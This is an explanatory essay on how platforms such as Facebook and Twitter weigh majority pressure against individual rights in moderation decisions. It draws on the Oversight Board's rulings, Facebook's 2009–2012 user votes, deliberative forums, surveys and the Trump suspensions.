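# Content moderation under public pressure: majority demands and individual rights in platform decisions

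## How platforms decide what stays up, and what counts as public pressure

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts and accounts a social media platform removes, restricts or leaves alone. Platform companies write the rules, build programs to enforce them and pay people to handle cases that can't be settled automatically. Users often try to influence these decisions. They vote when a company lets them, and otherwise they sign petitions, report posts in large numbers, organise boycotts or go to the press. These are all forms of public pressure, whether or not the people applying it are a majority. The hard cases are those in which many people want something removed, kept or restored, and the decision will restrict one person's speech or put that person in danger.

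### One post, from publication to final decision

Suppose a resident of a small town posts a photograph of a local councillor on Facebook with an insulting caption. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, first runs the post through a classifier, a program that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. If the score is above a set threshold, the system removes the post or limits its reach without human review. The lower the threshold, the more permitted posts the system wrongly removes, which are called false positives. Another program compares the photograph with a matching bank, a store of known images and videos, and acts automatically on any match.

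The photograph scores low and stays up. The councillor and 300 of her supporters then file user reports, which are complaints that the post breaks the rules. In the European Union, reporting illegal content to Meta took between 11 and 20 clicks, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*, and the company has now promised the European Commission a maximum of two. The promise settled a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on platforms, and spared Meta a fine (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). Shorter forms should bring in complaints from people who would have given up, and will also make organised reporting easier.

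Reports join a queue because reviewers cannot read everything. Software typically ranks them by how severe the harm might be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely a violation seems, and it closes some without human review. If the photograph gets far enough up the queue, an ordinary reviewer compares it with Meta's guidance and decides, usually knowing little about the town or the quarrel. Harder posts go to a specialist team that can weigh context, a step called escalation. Some outsiders can escalate posts directly. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a network of "Trusted Partners", made up of NGOs, humanitarian agencies and researchers from 113 countries, whose warnings Meta handles through a separate programme. In the second quarter of 2024, Meta resolved 81 per cent of the cases they raised within five days.

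According to Meta's *Further asked questions*, users can appeal both when Meta removes their own post and when it declines to remove someone else's. The European Commission had objected that Meta's complaint system gave users no way to explain why they were appealing. As part of a settlement, Meta will add a text box and room for three attachments. After Meta's final decision, users in either situation have fifteen days to take the case to the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta funds to review a selection of its decisions.

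### Where a majority's wishes can enter

The published rule only partly determines what happens to the photograph. Reviewers work from more specific internal guidance, which can differ from the public text. The Oversight Board says its advice led Meta to bring the public wording of its policy on violent and graphic content into line with the guidance reviewers used. Before that, users were subject to wording they could not read. The automated system can differ from both texts, because its behaviour depends on training examples, thresholds and matching banks, and only loosely on the wording of the rules.

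A campaign to ban or permit a whole kind of speech usually targets the written rule, because a few words there affect many speakers. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed" (loosely, "martyr") to people it had designated as dangerous, and this word led to more removals than any other. After Meta relaxed the rule on the Oversight Board's advice, the Board's data team counted 19.5 per cent more daily posts with over 50,000 views that contained the word. This before-and-after comparison covers a year in which much else happened, so the rule change may not explain the whole rise.

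Majority opinion influences the guidance to reviewers less visibly. Whether a word is a slur depends on how people in a country use it, so anyone who compiles a list of slurs for reviewers has to consider common usage to some extent. But most speakers may think a word is harmless while the people it describes hear it as a threat, and then someone at the company has to decide whose interpretation to follow. Meta audited its slur lists in 22 countries that held elections in 2024.

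An automated system can end up enforcing a majority's wishes without anyone deciding that it should. If engineers train a classifier on past reports and removals, it learns to remove content similar to what many people complained about before. This is hard to check from outside, and users whose posts disappear have little way to tell whether a glitch or a policy was responsible. When the Board criticised Meta in October 2026 for removing content linked to the "No Kings" protest movement and to the Brazilian election, Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics complained of suppression (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

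### Three meanings of "majority"

A platform with a million users might hold a vote on whether to close an account. If 10,000 people voted and 6,000 of them wanted it closed, that majority would be 60 per cent of voters but 0.6 per cent of all users. Nobody would know what the other 990,000 wanted. Some would not have cared, and many would never have seen the ballot.

The 10,000 who turned out are a mobilised group, meaning the people who voted, signed or reported, rather than all users. A vote at least shows how the mobilised group divided. Petitions and user reports do not, because people cannot sign against a petition or report to Facebook that a post is fine. Even with 300 reports against the councillor's photograph, nearly everyone else in town may have found it funny. A survey of a random sample would better reflect what all users want, although most respondents would be thinking about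 the question for the first time.

It is also unclear which users to count. Facebook's users worldwide are an odd group to poll about a national custom or a local insult, and a majority in the country concerned may be a tiny fraction of all users. People who claim that "users want this gone" need to specify which group of users they are counting before anyone can weigh the claim.

### When should numbers settle it?

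Majority deference means deciding a question the way most of the people concerned want because they want it. Ten thousand complaints may bring a death threat to a reviewer's attention, but a reviewer who then removes it because it breaks the rules is not deferring to the majority.

The case for deferring to users is that they must live under the rules and nobody elected the company. A few executives set the rules on speech for billions of people, and a user who dislikes those rules can leave only by leaving behind everyone she talks to there. Reasonable people differ about how much nudity or insult a public space should tolerate, and on such questions the people who will see the posts seem to have a better claim to decide than Meta's management. Handing the decision to experts gives the power to another small, unelected group. Users may also know things the company does not, such as what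 a phrase means in their town.

But majorities can also silence or endanger unpopular people, who need a rule that protects them regardless of how many people object, since popular speech seldom attracts a petition. The stakes are also unequal. Each of the 6,000 people who voted to close the account gains a little comfort from winning, while its owner loses her audience and perhaps her income. In these disputes, an individual right is one person's claim to speech, safety, equal treatment or fair procedure that the number of objectors alone does not override. Such a right can still give way to a serious harm or to another person's right, but somebody has to identify the harm rather than just count the people who object.

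Both sides often have rights at stake, which makes the conflict harder to resolve than a contest between a speaker and a crowd. Removing the photograph restricts the resident's speech. If the caption includes the councillor's home address, leaving it up may endanger her, and in that case the 300 people who reported it are asking Meta to protect one person. Recent entries in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* include both a removal and a restoration. In one, the Board required Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman by manipulating her likeness. In another, Meta had taken down a user's educational video about the anatomy of the vulva and put it back after the Board raised the user's appeal.

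Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between platforms and users in the EU. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), between April 2025 and March 2026 it overturned 52 per cent of the removals it was able to review and 63 per cent of the decisions to leave potentially harmful content up. Dissatisfied people chose to bring these disputes, so the percentages do not measure the error rate of moderation in general. But they suggest that neither removing content nor leaving it up is a safe default for platforms.

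### The Oversight Board

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), suggested "some sort of structure, almost like a Supreme Court" for the company, as Lawfare recounts. He announced concrete plans that November. The company set up a trust with $130 million in October 2019, and the Oversight Board began work in 2020. Its members included academics, media veterans and civil society figures.

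The trust exists to separate Meta's money from the Oversight Board's rulings. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), Meta appoints the trustees but cannot take back what it has paid in, and nobody may remove a Board member because of a content decision. Meta can, however, let the money run out. It added $13 million in May 2026, enough to fund the Board through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* cites an earlier press report that the company had considered dropping the project. Meta may also amend the bylaws on who can appeal, after consulting the Board and with the trustees' consent. Critics doubt that a body created and funded by Meta can be legitimate.

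For a standard case, the Board's staff assign five members to a panel, at random where possible, with at least one from the region that the content mainly affects. The panel deliberates in private, and every member must vote. The whole Board then reviews the draft and can send the case to a new panel. If members disagree, the published decision includes the dissent. The members who carried the decision are the Board majority and the dissenters are the Board minority; neither term refers to users. Meta must carry out a ruling on a post within seven days unless doing so could violate the law. It must respond publicly within sixty days to the Board's wider recommendations and to policy advisory opinions, which are general advice given at Meta's request, but it need not follow them.

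Oversight Board panels ask whether Meta followed its own policies, values and human rights commitments. The Board's *How we do our work* adds that the Board sometimes questions the policies themselves. To assess the human rights commitments, the Board borrows three questions from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty written for governments. It asks whether the rule is clear, whether its aim is legitimate, and whether the restriction is necessary and proportionate to that aim.

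The questions might apply to the anatomy video as follows, though the Board's own reasoning may differ. A nudity rule with an exception for education is clear only if a health teacher can tell in advance whether her video is allowed. Sparing children and unwilling viewers is a legitimate aim. Removal fails the third question, necessity, because a warning screen deters unwilling viewers and leaves the lesson available to everyone else. Meta restored the video behind such a screen. The number of people who wanted the video removed is not part of the test. Ten thousand complaints could matter only as evidence, for instance that the video was distressing people who had not chosen to watch it.

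The Board similarly treats public comments as information rather than votes. The Oversight Board (2024) says on its website that comments "give people a voice in our decisions", but its bylaws let only Board members vote on cases and contain no procedure for tallying comments. In one call for comments, reproduced by GFMD, the Board gave the public 14 days to answer set questions about posts showing prisoners of war, including how the law of armed conflict should guide Meta. The Board received more than 750 comments in a recent case about a banned Instagram account, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza*, with recurring complaints about bans that came without explanation or appeal. It upheld the ban and recommended an appeal process in which users can explain themselves in writing.

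Very few disputes reach a decision by the Oversight Board. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 cases, a third more than the year before, and Meta had referred only eight of them. It issued 65 decisions, or roughly one for every 8,600 cases received. A committee of members picks the cases by majority vote, and the Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the criteria as complexity and global significance. The decisions are therefore a poor guide to how often Meta gets things wrong. Thirty-one of them were summary decisions, which the Board issues only when Meta has already reversed itself, so nearly half the year's decisions concerned mistakes Meta had admitted. The pool of cases is also geographically uneven, with 33 per cent from the United States and Canada and 3 per cent from sub-Saharan Africa. A ruling can establish that a certain kind of error happens and set out reasons that apply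 to similar posts, but it cannot establish how common the error is or what most users would have preferred.

The Oversight Board's recommendations reach further than its rulings because they concern rules that apply to everyone. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that the company had responded to by the end of December 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that Meta has committed to implementing 80 per cent of them or exploring whether it can, so that figure includes recommendations it may not adopt. In August 2025, the Board found published proof that Meta had fully implemented 60 of the 317 recommendations issued by then and partially implemented 47.

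Meta's status labels also need careful reading. The Board had asked Meta to make sure that its Content Library, a tool for researchers, was a suitable replacement for an older tool, CrowdTangle. The Board proposed measuring success with a survey, in which at least 75 per cent of researchers, civil society groups and journalists should believe they could reasonably carry on their work. Meta does not mention such a survey in its progress update. It describes the recommendation as partially implemented, but gives its status as "Complete" and promises no further updates.

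## Facebook's user votes of 2009 to 2012 and what users say when asked

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let users vote on its terms of service and its policy on personal data, and promised to obey the result if enough of them took part. Users never voted on whether a particular post or account should stay, so the disputes were between users and the company rather than between a crowd and one person. The votes are relevant here because Facebook had committed in advance to a rule for when a majority would decide.

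The promise came out of a dispute over who controls people's information. In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms. *A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, describes the change as letting the company use people's information for advertising indefinitely after they had left the site. FindLaw noted that Facebook had announced the change only on a company blog, without telling users individually. About 150,000 users formed a protest group, according to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) by the American privacy organisation EPIC, and the company went back to the old terms.

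On 26 February Facebook (2009) published replacement documents and said that users would vote on them. The result would bind the company if more than 30 per cent of all active registered users voted. The site had 175 million users, so a binding vote needed 52.5 million of them, as Scientific American (2009) reported. Later changes would go to a vote only if 7,000 people commented on them first. Management remained free to make product decisions.

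Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues (2009), computer scientists at Cambridge, called Facebook's voting scheme "democracy theatre". Before anyone had voted, they pointed out in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme* that Facebook had given no reason for the 30 per cent threshold and could influence whether a vote reached it. Facebook would decide who counted as "active", how prominently to display the ballot and which alternatives to put on it.

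### Three votes

Facebook held one vote in 2009 and two in 2012. The turnout percentages and the numbers of votes needed in 2012 can be calculated from the vote counts and user totals the company published.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | more than 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Result | 74.3% for the new documents | 86.9% against | 88.1% against |
| Active users | about 200 million | more than 900 million | about 1.06 billion |
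| Turnout | 0.32% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Votes needed to bind | about 60 million | about 270 million | about 318 million |
| Documents adopted | the new ones | the new ones | the new ones |

In April 2009 users chose between the old documents and the new. The two sets overlapped heavily, and working out the differences took "an hour of eye-strain", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Turnout was just over a hundredth of the required 30 per cent, but Facebook waived the requirement and adopted the new documents anyway. In a statement reproduced in Consumerist's *Facebook Voting Has Ended; New Terms Being Considered Despite Small Turnout* (2009), it also said it would consider lowering the requirement for future votes, but three years later the requirement was still 30 per cent.

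Campaigners forced the June 2012 vote. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, set up a website that helped people post the 7,000 comments needed to trigger it, many of them copied from a ready-made text. Of the 342,632 people who then voted, 297,883 wanted to keep the existing documents, according to Facebook's statement in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. The company treated the result as advisory and adopted its own proposal.

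In November 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish the votes. Elliot Schrage, its vice-president for communications and public policy, argued that the 7,000-comment trigger had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality (Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*). He had a point, since Engelmann and colleagues found many copied messages among 5,269 comments from around the final vote, including declarations that wrongly claimed to stop Facebook from using the poster's data. But Facebook had chosen to count comments, which gave campaigners good reason to post thousands of identical ones, and it could have changed the trigger without abolishing the votes.

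The last vote ran for seven days and closed on 10 December. Voters chose between "proposed documents" and "existing documents", as the Los Angeles Times' *What Facebook users need to know about the big vote* (2012) explained. The proposed documents would end voting, change the filters on private messages, and let Facebook combine people's Instagram data with their Facebook profiles. Voters could not accept one change and reject another. The next day, Schrage announced the audited result in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), with 589,141 of 668,872 votes for the existing documents. Facebook adopted the proposed documents that same day.

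Facebook replaced the vote with a seven-day comment period with notice by email, a form for sending questions to the chief privacy officer, and webcasts in which she would answer some of them. None of these obliged Facebook to do anything. Schrage had already suggested in June that outside authorities now held the company to account, naming the US Federal Trade Commission, the Irish data protection commissioner and the US securities regulator (Schrage, in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*). Regulators can punish a company for breaking the law or its own privacy promises, but they do not ask users which lawful policy they would prefer.

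### Does low turnout void a vote?

Facebook's defence was that fewer than one user in a thousand had voted. The 589,141 people who rejected the final proposal made up about 0.06 per cent of active users, and a campaign had mobilised many of them. Goldman (2012), in *Facebook Isn't–and Shouldn't Be–A Democracy*, accepts that some threshold made sense, since without one a band of pranksters or a small interest group could rewrite the terms for everybody. (Elon Musk's later polls on Twitter had no turnout condition at all.)

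The 88 per cent vote against Facebook's proposal probably also exaggerates how unpopular the changes were among users as a whole, because supporters had less reason to vote than opponents did. The company was free to adopt the proposal if turnout fell short, so supporters could get what they wanted without voting. A vote in favour only brought turnout closer to the level at which opponents could win. The ballot also bundled several changes together, so the result can't show how many voters cared about keeping user votes and how many were objecting to the use of their Instagram data.

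However, no vote was ever likely to meet this condition. Goldman, a law professor, estimates that fewer than 1 per cent of users read any site's privacy policy, which would make a 30 per cent threshold at least thirty times too high. His figure is a rule of thumb, but the turnouts suggest that it was, if anything, an overestimate. The number of votes needed also rose as the site grew, from 60 million for the first vote to 318 million for the last. About as many people took part in the last vote as in the first, and the number needed was by then roughly 475 times the turnout.

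Facebook also controlled how people heard about the vote. Schrage said the company had notified users by email and in their news feeds, but some users complained afterwards that the notice had gone to a spam folder or arrived a day late. Facebook knew of a more effective method. In an experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 US congressional elections, messages showing people that their friends had voted measurably raised turnout. Engelmann and colleagues observe that the company did not use this method for its own ballots. The December ballot had a button for telling friends, but voters had to choose to click it. Better publicity might have doubled or tripled the turnout, but it would not have produced 318 million votes.

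Facebook's decision to waive the turnout threshold in 2009 damages its argument most. All three votes fell far short of the required 30 per cent, but the company followed the one that endorsed its proposal and overrode the two that rejected it. Its rules allowed this, since an advisory result leaves the decision with management, but votes don't restrain management if it follows only those it agrees with. By April 2009 Facebook also knew what turnout to expect, and it kept the threshold.

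The low turnout was good reason to doubt that the voters represented all users, but it didn't show that the other billion consented. By surveying 2,000 users chosen at random, Facebook could have estimated what the rest thought to within about two percentage points, which it could not do from the votes of 668,872 volunteers. *Facebook, Governance, and Virtual Representation*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, described another proposal, under which each user could appoint a proxy to deal with management and withdraw the appointment at any time.

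Even a perfect vote might have been the wrong way to settle some of these questions. If 60 per cent of users are happy to combine their Instagram and Facebook data, the other 40 per cent shouldn't necessarily have to. Goldman would rather let each user choose her own settings. That seems right for personal data, since one person can usually opt out without affecting anyone else. Individual settings work less well for posts. If someone publishes a woman's home address, she is not much safer even if most users have chosen to hide such posts.

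### Asking a sample instead

In 2022 Meta began consulting users through what it calls Community Forums. It recruits a sample of people, gives them briefing material, lets them question experts and discuss the issue in small groups, and then asks for their views. Sampling deals with the turnout problem, but Meta has no formal obligation to follow the results.

The pilot concerned climate posts that might mislead people but contained no claim that fact-checkers could prove false. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy, ran three online assemblies with 257 people in Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. Participants voted on whether to inform users (for example with a label), reduce the spread of the posts, prohibit them, or do nothing. All three assemblies put informing users first. BIT's fuller account reports that participants generally opposed reducing the spread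 of the posts because they thought it would stifle discussion. Its earlier summary had said nearly the opposite, that the assemblies wanted Meta to "curb the spread" of such content. Americans disagreed sharply about whether prohibition or inaction was the worst option, but people from across the political spectrum could accept labels and links. Community Notes, in which users write the added context themselves, relies on a similar preference for answering a post over removing it.

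When BIT asked Meta what it would do with these findings, the company listed a search tool for climate information, an expanded information page, work with academic experts and a web page explaining its policy. All four fit the assemblies' first choice. But Meta presented them as part of efforts already under way, so it is hard to say whether the 257 participants changed what the company did.

The next forum, held in December 2022, was far larger. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries, speaking 23 languages, spent a weekend discussing bullying and harassment in virtual reality (Meta gives the sample as 6,488). Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab designed it as a deliberative poll, in which participants answer the same questions before and after the discussion. A control group of similar size answered both questionnaires without taking part, so that the researchers could separate the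 effect of deliberation from that of other events in those weeks. Fourteen polling organisations recruited participants to represent the world's social media users, with China as the main exception. This population differs from that of virtual reality users, who would be subject to the rules.

The central question was how far a platform should police private spaces that people enter by invitation. Members of such a space have a claim to privacy, and a member whom others are harassing has a claim to safety. Participants considered 56 proposals, each with arguments on both sides. These are some of the results for private spaces:

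| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should have access to video recordings | 59% | 71% |
| Platforms should act against creators of spaces with repeated bullying | 57% | 67% |
| Such creators must take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Users should get a warning on entering such a space | 76% | 85% |
| Platforms should stop creators earning money from such spaces | 49% | 54% |
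| Platforms should ban creators from making further private spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Platforms should remove such spaces | 39% | 43% |

Discussion made participants more supportive of intervention on all of these proposals. A clear majority ended up willing to give platforms access to recordings from private spaces, which would reduce privacy for everyone in them, including people who had done nothing wrong. Yet most participants would not close a space where bullying had happened repeatedly. Two thirds agreed that platforms should "take action", but support fell by more than twenty points when the action was removal, so the first figure doesn't measure support for removal.

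Stanford's summary also lists the ban on earning money among the harsher penalties that participants did not endorse, although 54 per cent supported it. The researchers evidently wanted more than a bare majority before calling something a recommendation. That may well be sensible, but it means the people who report a forum's results also decide how large a majority a recommendation needs.

Goldman had argued that users don't want to make policy and would prefer a benevolent dictator who guesses what they like. The forum offers some evidence against him, since 82 per cent of participants said they would recommend the event to Meta as a way of making decisions, although these were people who had agreed to give up a weekend for it. Users may be willing to spend two days on a question when someone has arranged for them to be heard, even if they won't read forty pages of terms to cast one vote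 among a billion.

Meta says the forum "played a direct role" in one product change, a tool called mute assist that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. The forum was mainly about private spaces, though it also asked about public ones. Meta has since held three smaller forums, with 1,545 participants in 2023, 887 in 2024 and 503 in 2025, all about how AI systems should deal with their users. Meta chooses the topics, and its list of forums includes none on the hate speech rules it rewrote in January 2025.

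### What larger surveys find

Forum participants hear from experts and talk to one another first, which most users never do, so ordinary surveys come closer to what people think unprompted. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) described posts to 2,564 Americans and asked whether they would remove each one and what they would do about the account. Each post denied the Holocaust, the result of an election, the safety of vaccines or climate change. The researchers randomly varied who had posted the content, the person's politics and number of followers, whether it was a repeat offence and how much harm had resulted. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each detail affects the decision.

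Most respondents chose removal on all four subjects. They removed 71 per cent of the posts denying the Holocaust, 69 per cent of those denying an election result, 66 per cent of those against vaccination and 58 per cent of those denying climate change. They were more reluctant to suspend accounts than to remove posts. Severe harm and repeat offences made both penalties more likely, while the identity of the poster hardly mattered. On every subject, Republicans were less willing than Democrats or independents to remove posts or penalise accounts.

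The survey found 58 per cent support for removing climate denial, yet people in the BIT assemblies objected even to limiting the spread of misleading climate posts. Differences in content probably explain part of this, because the assemblies considered posts that fact-checkers could not refute, while the survey described falsehoods together with their consequences. The assemblies also offered labels as an alternative. The survey asked respondents to choose between removing a post and leaving it up, so some who chose removal might have settled for a label. The assemblies were also small and international, so the comparison can't isolate any one of these causes.

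*Content Warning* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2025) reports a Munich and Oxford survey of about 13,500 people in ten countries, which asked about kinds of speech instead of individual posts. Across all ten countries, 79 per cent thought platforms should remove incitement to violence, with 86 per cent in Germany and 63 per cent in the United States. Only 17 per cent thought users should be free to post offensive content in order to criticise particular groups, a view held by 29 per cent of Americans and 9 per cent of Brazilians. Views thus differ widely between countries, though a majority in each favoured removing incitement.

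On this evidence, most people put safety ahead of speech when the speech is a threat or a damaging falsehood. They hesitate to exclude the speaker, and they prefer a label to removal when a post is only misleading and a label is an option. But people answering a survey question about incitement don't have to decide whether the post is incitement. A reviewer who finds "somebody should pay him a visit" under a politician's photograph must first decide whether it is a threat, and people who agree that threats should be removed may disagree about that.

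## Donald Trump's accounts: a poll at Twitter, a ruling at Facebook

Facebook and Twitter both barred Donald Trump in the days after his supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and both let him back about two years later. Facebook referred its ban to the Oversight Board, whose members applied written rules and published their reasons. Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, asked users to vote yes or no on reinstating him. Trump's speech and the safety of anyone further violence might hurt were at stake in both cases, so they allow an unusually direct comparison between an expert ruling and a popular vote.

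### The suspensions

At 4:21 on the afternoon of the riot, Trump posted a one-minute video on Facebook and Instagram. He repeated his false claim of a stolen election and told the rioters to go home, adding "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video 80 minutes later. At 6:07 he posted a statement about "great patriots" that ended "Remember this day forever!", and Facebook took it down within eight minutes and blocked him from posting for a day. After worse news from the Capitol the next morning, the company extended the block "indefinitely", for at least the two weeks until Joe Biden took office. According to the Oversight Board's *Former President Trump’s suspension*, Facebook had previously removed five posts from his page for breaking its rules but had never restricted the account.

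Twitter banned Trump on 8 January over two tweets. In one, he promised that his voters would have a "GIANT VOICE" long into the future, and in the other he said he would not attend the inauguration. Neither tweet explicitly called for violence. According to the German broadcaster DW, Twitter thought they were likely to inspire his supporters to repeat the attack and saw signs that people were already taking them as encouragement. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, objected to a company suspending a sitting president at all.

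Facebook referred its own decision to the Board on 21 January. It asked whether it had been right to bar Trump indefinitely, and requested advice on suspending political leaders in general. Nick Clegg (2021), then the company's vice-president for global affairs, wrote in *Referring Former President Trump's Suspension From Facebook to the Oversight Board* that nobody at the company, including Mark Zuckerberg, could overrule the answer to the first question.

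### What the Board made of it

The Board received 9,666 public comments, of which 9,388, or 97 per cent, came from the United States and Canada. Only 19 came from sub-Saharan Africa and seven from Central and South Asia, although the Board's advice would affect politicians there too. In its decision, the Board listed the subjects people had raised, including political bias and the clarity of Facebook's rules, but did not report how many commenters wanted Trump back.

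Trump also submitted a statement through the American Center for Law and Justice and an administrator of his page. He argued that both posts had "merely called for peace and safety" and that the Board should defer to American law, which strongly protects political speech. He also complained that Facebook had justified the suspension with a rule about peaceful transfers of power that did not exist until after the riot.

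On 5 May 2021 the Board upheld the restriction but rejected its indefinite length. It reached both conclusions by applying the human rights test of clarity, legitimate aim and necessity.

The Board thought Facebook's rule was clear enough in this case, but the penalty was not. The rule prohibited praise of people engaged in violence. The Board had criticised it before as vague, but had no doubt that it applied to praising rioters while they were inside the Capitol. Facebook's published rules allowed it to suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently, but did not provide for indefinite suspension. Trump could not find out what would end his suspension, and Facebook gave the Board no example of anyone else who had received one like it.

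The second question, whether Facebook had a legitimate aim, was easier. Facebook was trying to protect public order, people's lives and the right of voters to have an election result respected, which are all legitimate aims under the treaty. The Board added that a company may not use such aims as a pretext for suppressing speech that is merely disagreeable or offensive. So if the posts had carried no danger, the offense they caused would not have given Facebook a legitimate aim, however many users were offended.

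To judge necessity, the Board used six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, a guide that experts wrote with United Nations support to help governments decide when speech amounts to punishable incitement:

- **Context.** Violence was under way, after two months of unfounded claims about the election.
- **Speaker.** Trump was president, which gave his words authority and might have led followers to think they could act with impunity.
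- **Intent.** The Board did not claim to know what he intended, but considered that he probably knew, or should have known, that his posts risked legitimising violence.
- **Content.** He praised the rioters in the same posts in which he told them to go home.
- **Reach.** He had at least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram.
- **Imminence.** Members of Congress were calling the White House for help as he posted.

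The Board did consider how many followers Trump had, because a post that reaches more people can do more harm, whatever those people think of him.

The decision is weakest on alternatives. A restriction is necessary only if nothing milder would work, and the Board asked Facebook whether its own design had amplified Trump's posts after the election. Facebook declined to say, and in all it refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions and answered two only in part. The Board admitted that this made it hard to judge whether milder measures, taken earlier, might have been enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, had urged the Board to delay its ruling until Facebook commissioned an independent study of how its design had contributed. In *Knight Institute Responds to Oversight Board’s Decision*, the institute's director, Jameel Jaffer, nevertheless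 called the result "thoughtful and persuasive". The missing answers bear mainly on whether Facebook could have avoided the emergency, and less on the choice it faced on 6 January, when the riot had already begun.

A minority of the Board wanted to go further and take account of older posts, including "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", which Trump wrote during the racial justice protests of May 2020. It also thought that before any return, Facebook should be satisfied that he had stopped making the election claims in the way that had justified the suspension. Facebook should also try to get him to withdraw his praise of the rioters, in the minority's view. The majority did not comment on the older posts. It refused to choose a penalty and told Facebook to set one within six months.

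### Two years, with conditions

Facebook settled on a two-year suspension, counted from 7 January 2021. According to the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, the company based this on a protocol it had only just adopted for public figures during civil unrest. The published version, Meta's *Restricting accounts of public figures during civil unrest* (2023), allows restrictions of one month to two years, so Trump received the maximum. An end date was still an improvement for him, because it obliged the company to look at his case again. But Facebook wrote the scale after the posts it was punishing, so the complaint about rules invented after the event applies to the new penalty as well as the old one.

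Trump responded by calling the decision an insult to the "record-setting 75M people" who had voted for him, according to BizPac Review's *Trump fires off blistering response to FB’s suspension announcement* (2021). Their votes for president are weak evidence of what they thought Facebook should do. They did have an interest in hearing him, which the Board had already recognised when it wrote that suspending a politician affects people's right to hear political leaders "whether they support them or not". On that view, a candidate with 75,000 voters has the same kind of claim as one with 75 million.

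When the two-year suspension ran out, Meta had to decide whether the danger had receded. Meta (2023) argued that the public should normally be able to hear from a former president who is running again, so extending the suspension would require extraordinary circumstances. On 25 January 2023, it announced that Trump could return. Meta would suspend him for between one month and two years if he broke the rules again, and it might limit the reach of posts that broke no rule but tried, for example, to discredit a coming election.

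Even civil rights organisations disagreed about Trump's reinstatement. Ortutay and Colvin (2023), in *Donald Trump is reinstated to Facebook after 2-year ban*, quote the president of the NAACP, who accused Meta of "putting profits above people's safety". The American Civil Liberties Union supported the decision. So did Jaffer, who said Trump had no right to be on the platform but that the public had an interest in hearing candidates directly. That argument would do little for a suspended user whom the public has little interest in hearing. She would have to rely on her own right to speak and to a fair procedure.

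Meta dropped the special penalties in July 2024, four months before the presidential election. It said it wanted parity among the candidates, according to Axios' *Meta removes Trump account restrictions ahead of 2024 election* (2024). In the protocol, Meta now promised to review such penalties periodically, weighing its duty to "allow political expression" against its duty "to avoid serious risks to other human rights". Both phrases come from the Board's ruling, which Meta had cited eighteen months earlier as its reason for introducing the penalties.

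### Musk's two polls

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. He had already called the ban on Trump "morally bad", but he first promised to leave such decisions to a "content moderation council with widely diverse viewpoints". "No major content decisions or account reinstatements will happen before that council convenes," he wrote (Hearing, 2022, *Musk is running a new poll*). No council convened, and on Friday 18 November he posted a 24-hour poll on his own account asking whether to reinstate Trump. More than 15 million accounts voted, 51.8 per cent of them yes. "The people have spoken," Musk announced, adding "Vox Populi, Vox Dei" (the voice of the people is the voice of God). Trump's account reappeared shortly afterwards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Musk restores Trump’s Twitter account after online poll*.

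The following Wednesday, Musk polled users on whether Twitter should offer "a general amnesty to suspended accounts", provided that they had not broken the law or engaged in "egregious spam". AFP's *Musk poll shows respondents want to reinstate suspended Twitter accounts* (2022) reports that 72.4 per cent of the 3.16 million votes were in favour. Musk said the amnesty would begin within a week.

The yes votes look smaller compared with Twitter's user base. Hearing gives 250 million regular users, while AFP gives 450 million who used the platform at least monthly.

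| | Trump's account | General amnesty |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | about 15 million | 3.16 million |
| Share voting yes | 51.8% | 72.4% |
| Number voting yes | about 7.8 million | about 2.3 million |
| Yes votes as a share of 250 million users | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Yes votes as a share of 450 million users | 1.7% | 0.5% |

Turnout in the Trump poll was about 6 per cent of regular users. That is nearly twenty times the best turnout in Facebook's votes on its terms, but only a fifth of the 30 per cent Facebook had required. Clicking once to vote on a famous person is much less work than comparing two sets of legal documents.

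The voters had selected themselves. Musk had 118 million followers, and many other users may never have seen the poll. The vote was close, so many opponents of Trump's return must have voted, even if Musk's followers shared his views and tilted the result. Some of those opponents may have come through critics such as the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who answered the poll with video of the riot. It is impossible to tell from the votes whether Twitter's users as a whole were more or less favourable to Trump than those who voted.

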